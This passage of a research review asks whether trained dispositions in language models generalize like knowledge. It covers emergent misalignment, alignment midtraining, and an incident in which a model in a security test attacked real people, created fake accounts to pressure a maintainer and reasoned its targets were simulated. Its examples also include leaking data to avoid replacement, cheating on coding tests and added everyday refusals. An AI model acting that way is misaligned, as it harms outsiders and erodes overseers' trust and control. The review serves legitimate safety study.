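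They also measured the model's preferences, which allows a rare comparison of knowledge and preferences under the same change of weights. The gap between the model's belief in real things and in made-up ones fell from 87.4 points to 31.4, which is 36 percent of its original size. The decisiveness of its preferences, which is zero for a model that chooses at random, fell from 65.3 to 33.4, which is 51 percent of its original level. Its average on general ability tests fell only from 80.7 to 75.1. The comparison is a little biased against knowledge, because the documents encouraged the model to take invented names seriously. Even so, one kind of knowledge declined proportionally more than preferences did here.

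To change only the stage of training, Nutter and colleagues then trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished chatbot. The new beliefs were about as strong, but the gap between real and made-up things stayed at 69.7 points and decisiveness stayed at 44.5. The damage to other beliefs and preferences therefore came partly from training the model after post-training, regardless of what the documents taught.

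### Facts a model never learned

Leaving a fact out of the training data is the surest way to keep a model from knowing it. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered text on a sensitive part of biology. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning quickly undid those later safeguards but taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject. Filtering left the models truly ignorant of the subject, and the comparison confirms that most unlearning falls far short of that.

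Filtering seems to be less effective against dispositions than against facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another group that had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or to comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge. This is a hypothesis, but it points to a real difference between facts and dispositions, since a model can easily learn to be rude without having read much rude text but can't learn a telephone number it hasn't read. The hypothesis has little bearing on how well an objective survives.

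### Kind of content or stage of training

Pretrained facts and post-trained refusals differ both in kind of content and in the stage at which the model learned them. Separating the effects of these two differences requires studying dispositions that a model learned early.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text, making up about 1 percent of the total. The resulting base model chose the worse of two actions in 9 percent of test scenarios, compared with 45 percent for an ordinary base model. After both models received the same post-training and a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9 and 34 percent.

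The difference survived another 728 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning. The improvement that post-training had made in the ordinary model also survived, although elasticity predicts that the model should slip back toward its pretrained behavior. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, all the models became broadly misaligned, and the early training did not meaningfully protect them.

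In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on refusals and cautionary rewrites of harmful text, starting after 0, 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. Under ordinary sampling, the models that started at 0 or 20 percent stayed safest after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics problems. An earlier start also meant more safety text in total, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

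The table puts a measured case in each combination of content and stage.

| | Learned in pretraining | Learned in later training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | After unlearning, retraining on other facts recovered at least 88% of accuracy (Deeb and Roger) | The same procedure recovered under 35% with two of three methods (Deeb and Roger) |
| Dispositions | Good choices survived post-training and harmless fine-tuning, but not narrow harmful fine-tuning (Tice and colleagues) | Safe answers fell from 100% to 0% after ten examples (Zheng and colleagues) |

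The top row gives the clearest comparison, because the test is the same and both cells concern facts. The large difference between them must come from the stage or amount of training, or from how well connected the facts are, not from a contrast between knowledge and objectives. In the right-hand column, late facts and late refusals are both easy to remove.

A true difference between knowledge and objectives would appear in the left-hand column, but none of these studies tried to change both an early fact and an early disposition in the same way. Narrow harmful training did overcome the early disposition, so such a difference remains possible. However, that training pushed directly against good behavior, and the studies included no equivalent training against the models' factual knowledge.

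The results in the lower right cell also vary more than one case suggests. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits made a model's good behavior harder to remove. Some backdoors also persist through safety training. On balance, the evidence suggests that much of the apparent gap in fine-tuning experiments arises because the training comes late and there is little of it, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if the training were equal.

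### One fact, all facts and one habit

Even with equal training, the comparison wouldn't be quite fair, because the changes differ in size. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to overwrite one fact, although fewer might have been enough. Training on ten examples can make a chatbot comply with nearly every harmful request it used to refuse.

This is less surprising given a rough count of the bits each change requires. The five groups of facts in Deeb and Roger's test contain 785 answers, each one of four options. Specifying a new answer takes two bits, so overwriting them all takes 1,570 bits. Switching a model from refusing all harmful requests to answering them all takes only one bit, if the model can already recognize such requests and can already both comply and refuse. Removing every fact a model knows would be a far larger change than either of these.

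The closest factual equivalent of losing all refusals would be a model that answered every question wrongly after ten examples. Researchers may well be able to produce one, but most would say it had become dishonest, not that it had lost its knowledge. If a change as small as the one that removes refusals affects all of a model's facts at once, it is a change in the model's disposition.

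## Experiments that train one disposition and test others

Training a language model in one disposition can change others that are absent from the training examples. To measure this, researchers train a model on one kind of behavior, then test it on another kind of task without further training. These experiments are more like the moved-coin experiment than the fine-tuning attacks on refusals are, because they test generalization rather than persistence.

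### Bad behavior that spreads

The best-known result of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow sort of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of work by Betley and colleagues, describes how they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws. Afterward the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, some suggesting that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

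*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that such a model can still refuse a direct harmful request while giving worse answers to open-ended questions, so it has not simply lost its refusals. This fits the earlier evidence that refusal is one behavior among many. The paper reports the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment also varied from question to question. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning helped predict how aligned its answer would be afterward, so what the model had learned earlier seems to influence where the bad behavior appears.

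Fine-tuning on wrong answers in fields other than coding can have the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated questions in eight such fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

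Wang and colleagues got the same effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding a reasoning model for inaccurate answers. A single reward carries far less information than a written example of a bad answer, so they infer that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

More natural training data had weaker effects. Models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. Data written by people produced broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Broad misalignment may therefore arise by accident less easily than results from the synthetic datasets suggest.

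### A persona from pretraining

To find out what the narrow training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, like the refusal direction. They trained the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text, because they suspected that the representations that matter for generalization form during pretraining.

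They then compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and strengthened each one in the original model. The ten that produced the most misalignment included one they call the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Some of the misaligned reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy" persona while working out their answers.

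This helps explain why the training spreads. The examples fit the objective "give bad advice about cars", but they also fit "act like someone who gives bad advice", and the network had already learned from its pretraining text what such characters are like. The examples leave the goal as ambiguous as CoinRun's training levels did, but the language model, unlike the CoinRun agent, could adopt an objective already present in the network. The persona features are good evidence for the theoretical argument that a disposition in a shared network can generalize as broadly as the concept it attaches to.

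### Broad spread and correct spread

Emergent misalignment is a strong counterexample to the idea that dispositions are inherently narrow. It is much weaker evidence about whether they generalize as their trainers intend. A disposition can spread broadly, appearing in situations unlike those of training, without producing the behavior the trainers wanted there, as the coin agent's habit of running to the right did.

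Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to write flawed code so that its engineers can test a security scanner. The company wants the model to write flawed code on request and otherwise behave as before. If the model also starts recommending bank robbery, the training has generalized further than the company intended.

The misalignment caused by training on insecure code could count as goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed it with 200 harmless examples, so the fine-tuned model had still been capable of behaving decently outside its coding tasks, even though it did not. The main difference from CoinRun is that the wrong goal here is broader than the intended one.

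The slogan that capabilities generalize further than alignment combines two claims, that learned dispositions are fragile and that they spread in ways the trainers did not intend. Evidence that a bad disposition spreads widely counts against the first claim but not the second. Testing the second requires an experiment in which the trainers want the behavior to spread.

### Rewarding good traits

OpenAI ran such an experiment in June 2026 for *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. A language model wrote conversations that each called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks, in one of 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. These conversations made up 5 percent of the data in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The comparison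 model got the same amount of ordinary training without these conversations.

The researchers tested both models on 53 benchmarks, built independently of the training data, that measure alignment, safety and benefit to users. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

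In a more demanding version, all the added conversations were about health. The model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 benchmarks, most of which had little to do with medicine. On coding problems whose tests can only be passed by cheating, the score rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where higher means less cheating. The score for avoiding deception in written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The score on a general test of misalignment also improved, from 0.840 to 0.877, but that could have been due to chance. In a blog post about *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the researchers say the transfer from health surprised them at first, and they compare it to the broad misalignment that training on bad health advice produces.

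The gains depended on what the training rewarded. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative benchmarks improved significantly. The trait-trained model also did better on 14 of 16 benchmarks built from real use, although the average gain, 3.6 points, was smaller than on artificial tests.

Most of this spread seems correct, but some of it is doubtful. The trait-trained model refused 23.9 percent of the requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 percent for the comparison model, and many of those requests deserved a refusal. But refusals also rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent in everyday conversations, where the increase is harder to justify. Refusals don't explain the whole improvement, because the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 benchmarks when both models answered.

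It is also unclear how unfamiliar the benchmarks were to the model. Part of the researchers' hypothesis is that a test of cheating in code and a lesson in truthfulness about medicine, though very different on the surface, may depend on the same tendency to be honest. If they are right, the model faced new subjects but not an entirely new kind of choice. However, their measurements suggest that the tendencies only partly overlap. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment benchmarks were only weakly related, with an average rank correlation of 0.107, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

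After the same training, accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 71.5 to 76.2 percent, and the share of realistic software tasks completed rose from 23.4 to 30.5 percent. This is one of the few experiments to measure both dispositions and skills outside the material used to train the dispositions, and both improved.

The researchers also tested persistence by fine-tuning models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

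| Benchmark | Fall in the model without trait training | Fall in the trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Professional health questions | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's written rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice. The trait-trained model resisted mainly the spread of bad behavior to other subjects. But the comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

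A prompt telling the model to play a harmful medical adviser had a similar effect. The average score on five health benchmarks fell from 0.395 to 0.144 in the comparison model and from 0.455 to about 0.336 in the trait-trained one. This comparison is fairer because both models had received the same amount of reinforcement learning. Since a prompt does not change the weights, the result is further evidence of generalization, although OpenAI counts it as persistence.

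### Cheese and the reasons for liking it

Reinforcing good traits acts on dispositions directly, while another method changes what a model has read before behavioral training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in May, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents discussing a model spec, a developer's description of how its models should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations.

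In their simplest experiment, Li and colleagues wrote conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they favor affordable things, because they favor American things, or just as a matter of taste. Li and colleagues wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by attachment to America. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

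The two models generalized differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less, so the documents apparently supplied a reason and the conversations taught the model to act on it.

Language models differ in this way from agents that have separate parts. In PlaNet, a better dynamics model would not change how the reward model scores outcomes. In the cheese experiment, the models learned their objectives from identical examples, but which objective they learned depended on the text they had been trained on beforehand. Knowledge and objective therefore can't be treated as generalizing independently in a language model, because one can affect how the other generalizes.

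However, a spec describes how the model itself should behave, so thousands of pages of documents about it may train the disposition directly as well as inform the model.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations in which the model had no tools and made no such discovery. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent took a harmful action.

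| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on the first stage of deliberative alignment. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. The combination's advantage over fine-tuning alone shrank, though, when Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 conversations. Qwen3 then reached almost zero harmful actions with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. At that point the test was too easy to show a difference between the two methods.

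They also compared specs that shared the same five rules. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action, in 20 percent of cases for Qwen2.5. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12 percent, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2 percent. Better understanding of a rule evidently made it harder to misapply, the opposite of what happens when a planner with a wrong reward model gets a better dynamics model.

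### Stories about well-behaved AI

Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported a much less encouraging result with Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues had added the stories to a model's pretraining text. They had based them on their test questions, but the rate of misaligned choices also fell, from 40 to 6 percent, on questions from a textbook for which they had written no stories. Adding the stories only in midtraining gave most of the benefit.

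OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to reproduce this in a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount of their stories about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar problems) and no safety training.

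On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but they differed less on the textbook questions than on those the stories were based on. In conversations, the model that had read about good AI and the one that had read about bad AI scored about the same on all but two tests, and each did better on one of those two. Both generally matched or beat the model that had read neither. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that can be passed only by cheating, all three had the same average score.

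OpenAI suggests that reading stories about misbehavior, however they end, may make the subject more salient to a model and so help it learn good behavior later. Tice and colleagues had similarly found that their model trained on stories of bad AI behaved better after post-training than an ordinary one. If OpenAI is right, the stories had a broad effect in conversations that depended little on their moral.

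### Why the results differ

The amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Li and colleagues used only 41 million in their scaling test, and Tice and colleagues got a large effect from about 500 million near the end of base training. The designs also differ in several other ways.

| Study | What the documents describe | Training after the documents | What the tests ask for |
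|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems choosing well in dilemmas | Example conversations and preferences, some about safety | A choice between two actions in a dilemma |
| OpenAI | The same | Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | The same choices, then conversations and agent tasks |
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons behind it | Conversations that follow the spec | Actions by an agent that may be replaced |

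Tice and colleagues' tests resemble their documents, which makes success easier. OpenAI also found an effect on those tests, so its result limits the scope of theirs more than it contradicts it. Li and colleagues' agent test is very different from their fine-tuning conversations but close in subject to their spec, which was about self-preservation.

The training that follows the documents probably matters more. In Li and colleagues' experiments, that training included demonstrations of the behavior the documents explained. OpenAI's reasoning training included nothing comparable to make the model act on the stories it had been trained on. OpenAI's researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, so the experiment doesn't show what the stories would have added to full post-training.

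In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied these conditions in a single invented world. A model acts as a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading ships. It can follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by considerations such as who has had the fewest runs this year, or maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about either dispatchers who follow the charter or dispatchers who maximize profit, then on 8,192 assignments where the charter and profit favored the same crew.

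When the two motives later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, and the model that had read about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. This confirms the cheese result on a larger model. But when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2 percent, with ones that favored profit over the charter, the first model followed the charter 13 percent of the time. When the replacements instead favored the charter over profit, the second model chose the cheapest crew 46 percent of the time.

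The coin agents were just as sensitive to a few training levels with the coin moved. In both cases, most of the training examples carry no information about which goal is right, so the few that do can decide the matter. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of this:

odds after training = odds before training × (probability of the examples under one motive / probability of the examples under the other).

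Assignments that both motives favor have a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them changes the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the documents make the charter a million times more likely than profit to be the motive, and that in a conflict a charter-follower would pick the cheap crew 5 percent of the time and a profit-seeker 95 percent. Each conflicting example then divides the odds by 19, and five of them divide the odds by about 2.5 million, making profit the likelier motive. Training a network is not Bayesian inference, but the calculation makes it less surprising that 164 examples can outweigh 190 million tokens. Real post-training data comes from many sources, and 2 percent of its examples could easily conflict with a spec.

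When asked in conversation, the model that had switched to profit still recited the charter's rules and said it preferred following them to making a profit, both about as often as the model that did follow them. This looks much like the gap between learned dynamics and learned objectives, since the model's behavior changed while its knowledge stayed intact. But the 164 examples trained the model's choices and not its memory of the rules, so the comparison was biased toward finding that knowledge intact.

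Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. Baines and colleagues trained another model on ambiguous assignments in two ways. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model that had read about the charter followed it 34 percent more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8 percent, and both models mostly chose profit. When the models reasoned in writing, the one that had read about the charter sometimes quoted it word for word and then chose the cheap crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. This may partly explain why OpenAI's stories had so little effect after reasoning training.

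Finally, they tested whether the documents could extend training to rules that the training examples did not demonstrate. They fine-tuned models on examples covering five of the charter's seven clauses and tested the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two 53 percent of the time if it had read about the charter and 19 percent if it had not. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without showing dispatchers applying them. So the documents helped partly by providing more examples of the behavior, and description alone, which is most like knowledge, had a smaller effect.

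### Skills that do not transfer

When a trained disposition fails to transfer, that is evidence of a gap only if skills taught in a similar way transfer better. Skills learned in post-training often fail to transfer too, and sometimes a model seems to have lost a skill it still has.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a clear example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label A or B before ordinary multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and declines to answer under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After training, the model played each character about half the time.

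Next they used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions with label A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 percent. On the same questions with label B, it fell from 40 percent to zero, because the model now nearly always played Alice. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

Their mathematics treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has a share wᵢ of the answers and earns an average reward rᵢ in training. Each share is proportional to e raised to an adjustable number ηᵢ, and training changes that number at the rate

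wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the whole mixture).

If Alice and Bob start with equal shares and earn 0.6 and 0 on label A, the average is 0.3, so Alice's share rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy that earns less than the highest reward eventually disappears from the mixture. The formula doesn't depend on what a policy does outside training, so a model can improve on one set of questions while becoming useless on another.

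Barzdukas and colleagues call this policy selection, because the model could still answer the questions and training only changed which character answered. Someone who tested its skills under label B would conclude that it had lost the ability completely, when only its disposition had changed. The same mistake is possible in any comparison between knowledge and objectives that relies on test scores alone. In another version, the labels were years, and training on questions marked 2025 improved the answers for that year but not for 2026 or 2027. They stress that these models are artificial and may not resemble failures that arise naturally.

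Training on mathematics is a more natural case. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not carry over to other subjects. They then trained the base version of Qwen3-14B only on mathematics, using different methods. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks and on four others that need little reasoning, such as tests of following instructions and answering questions about a conversation.

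| Training on mathematics | Mathematics | Tasks that need little reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuning on another model's solutions, with long reasoning | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning on another model's solutions, without long reasoning | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning on solutions with long reasoning greatly improved the model's mathematics scores but cut its other scores by more than half. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved both sets of scores. The two methods trained the same skill, so its effect on other abilities depends heavily on how the model learned it. A later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the difference to whether a model trains on its own answers or another model's, regardless of the type of training signal.

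Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that skills will transfer, either. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) sorted 44,785 problems by similarity and trained models on 2,000 similar ones. The models improved most on problems like those they were trained on, improved less on more distant ones, and got worse on the most distant. Dispositions also don't follow a simple rule about training methods. Emergent misalignment spreads after both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning spread OpenAI's beneficial traits but weakened the charter's influence.

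Baines and colleagues came close to testing a value and a skill in the same way. Alongside the charter, they invented a programming language, Python 4, with odd rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about all the rules, then on examples that used only some of them. The models learned the rules in the examples, but models of every size used the other rules less as this second stage of training went on. With the charter, the documents had at least somewhat improved how well models followed the clauses that weren't demonstrated. The two settings differ too much to conclude that values generalize better than skills, but nothing in the results suggests that values generalize worse.

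## What advanced models do in unfamiliar situations

The transfer experiments put models in situations that researchers had designed. A few unplanned incidents from 2026 look much like the coin agent's run to the wall, with a model working skilfully at something nobody wanted.

### An attack during a security test

The main case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and it turned off the filters that developers use to block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, it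 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

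Mythos 5 was clearly still skilful, but it may have misunderstood the situation, because it described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If it believed that, it made a factual mistake, and its disposition not to harm people may have been intact.

In July, Anthropic said that in some earlier incidents in its own tests, Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

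### Replaying the incident

In October, AISI published a study of the July incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and a summary of the study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026). The researchers tested whether a factual mistake explained the attack. When an agent's history grows too long to keep, the agent works from a summary of it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for the people involved. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the internet connection was live, that the maintainer was not an authorized target and that the attack would affect real people.

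They let the model continue the task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the replies so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its attack rate did not change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack every time. With an added section explicitly ordering it not to attack, it stopped in 22 of 25 runs and continued in the other three.

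Mythos 5 had the same weights and the same summary whether it was acting or answering, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. Unlike the original incident, this result therefore separates knowing that an act is harmful from refraining from it. The 22 runs in which the model stopped show that it was mostly capable, in Shah and colleagues' sense, of leaving the maintainer alone, but it did not do so without the order.

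The design has some weaknesses. The count of attacks includes runs in which the model only prepared an attack. The summary still listed ways of continuing the attack among its next steps, so the clarifications conflicted with an existing plan. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that developers would usually put limits on a task in the main instructions, where a model might take them more seriously.

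### Beliefs that follow the task

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 90 percent of its answers it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In 12 percent it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although the date was correct. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models gave fewer such reasons, so Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning rather than a lack of ability. In motivated reasoning, the model favors conclusions that let it continue its task.

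The researchers also repeated the question after every turn of an attack. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during the attack. It judged that this evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and in favor of a link in one run.

Anthropic found something similar in its own Mythos 5 incident. Separate copies of the model that saw each piece of evidence without the task history were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task.

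This makes the comparison with agents like PlaNet harder. PlaNet's dynamics model predicts the same result for an action however highly its reward model scores that result. In Mythos 5, the aim of finishing the exercise seems to have affected what the model accepted as fact. In the cheese experiment, the influence went the other way, and what a model had read affected which values it learned. If Mythos 5's aim did affect what it accepted as fact, its knowledge was partly impaired during the attack, and its disposition doesn't fully explain the failure.

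In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 behaved more as one would expect after a factual mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the fictional target had the same name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model attacked much less often. Even Mythos 5 stood down in Anthropic's incident once the evidence of a real internet connection was unambiguous, so the facts had some effect on its behavior.

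### Other models

Of the seven models in AISI's main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replays. The other six often attacked even though, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior remained clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The other models' answers to the two questions were not always consistent, and it is unclear which answer better reflects what they knew.

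Järviniemi and colleagues also wrote 100 similar simulated scenarios to measure how common the behavior was. The table shows how often each model attempted the last step of an attack on an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Attempted the last step | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
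| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate can have causes other than a good disposition. GPT-5.5 never attempted the last step, but mainly because it identified practical obstacles, so its rate of zero is weak evidence of a good disposition. A more capable model with the same disposition might have gone further. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. GPT-6 Astra usually stated, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network.

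The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of its runs. A model that recognizes such a test is arguably back in a familiar situation, so its good behavior there is poor evidence of how its disposition generalizes.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Anthropic's September assessment provides some evidence for better training, since adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But the rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about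 80 percent of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

### What incidents cannot show

Langosco and colleagues knew where the coin was in every training level, so they could say exactly how the test levels differed. Nobody has published a comparable description of Mythos 5's training. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have generalized less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but say checking this would require detailed information about the training.

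The closest available evidence concerns Anthropic's tests. Before release, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behavior as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 attempted the last step more than seven times as often. Anthropic says it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. This evidence fits a disposition that holds only in familiar situations. However, Anthropic's statement covers only its tests, and the training may have differed from them.

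A trained drive to finish tasks could explain the same behavior without any failure of generalization. AISI's incident report says the agent acted as it did to complete the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had given it the impression that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told it not to deceive outsiders. If training rewarded finishing tasks by any means that worked, Mythos 5 learned the rewarded objective, which generalized well. If training neither rewarded nor penalized harming outsiders, the case is much closer to CoinRun, where the training levels were consistent with more than one goal.

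Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning and found examples of it during reinforcement learning, but these did not become more common as training went on. This is some evidence against the idea that the training directly rewarded such reasoning. The company found no single cause.

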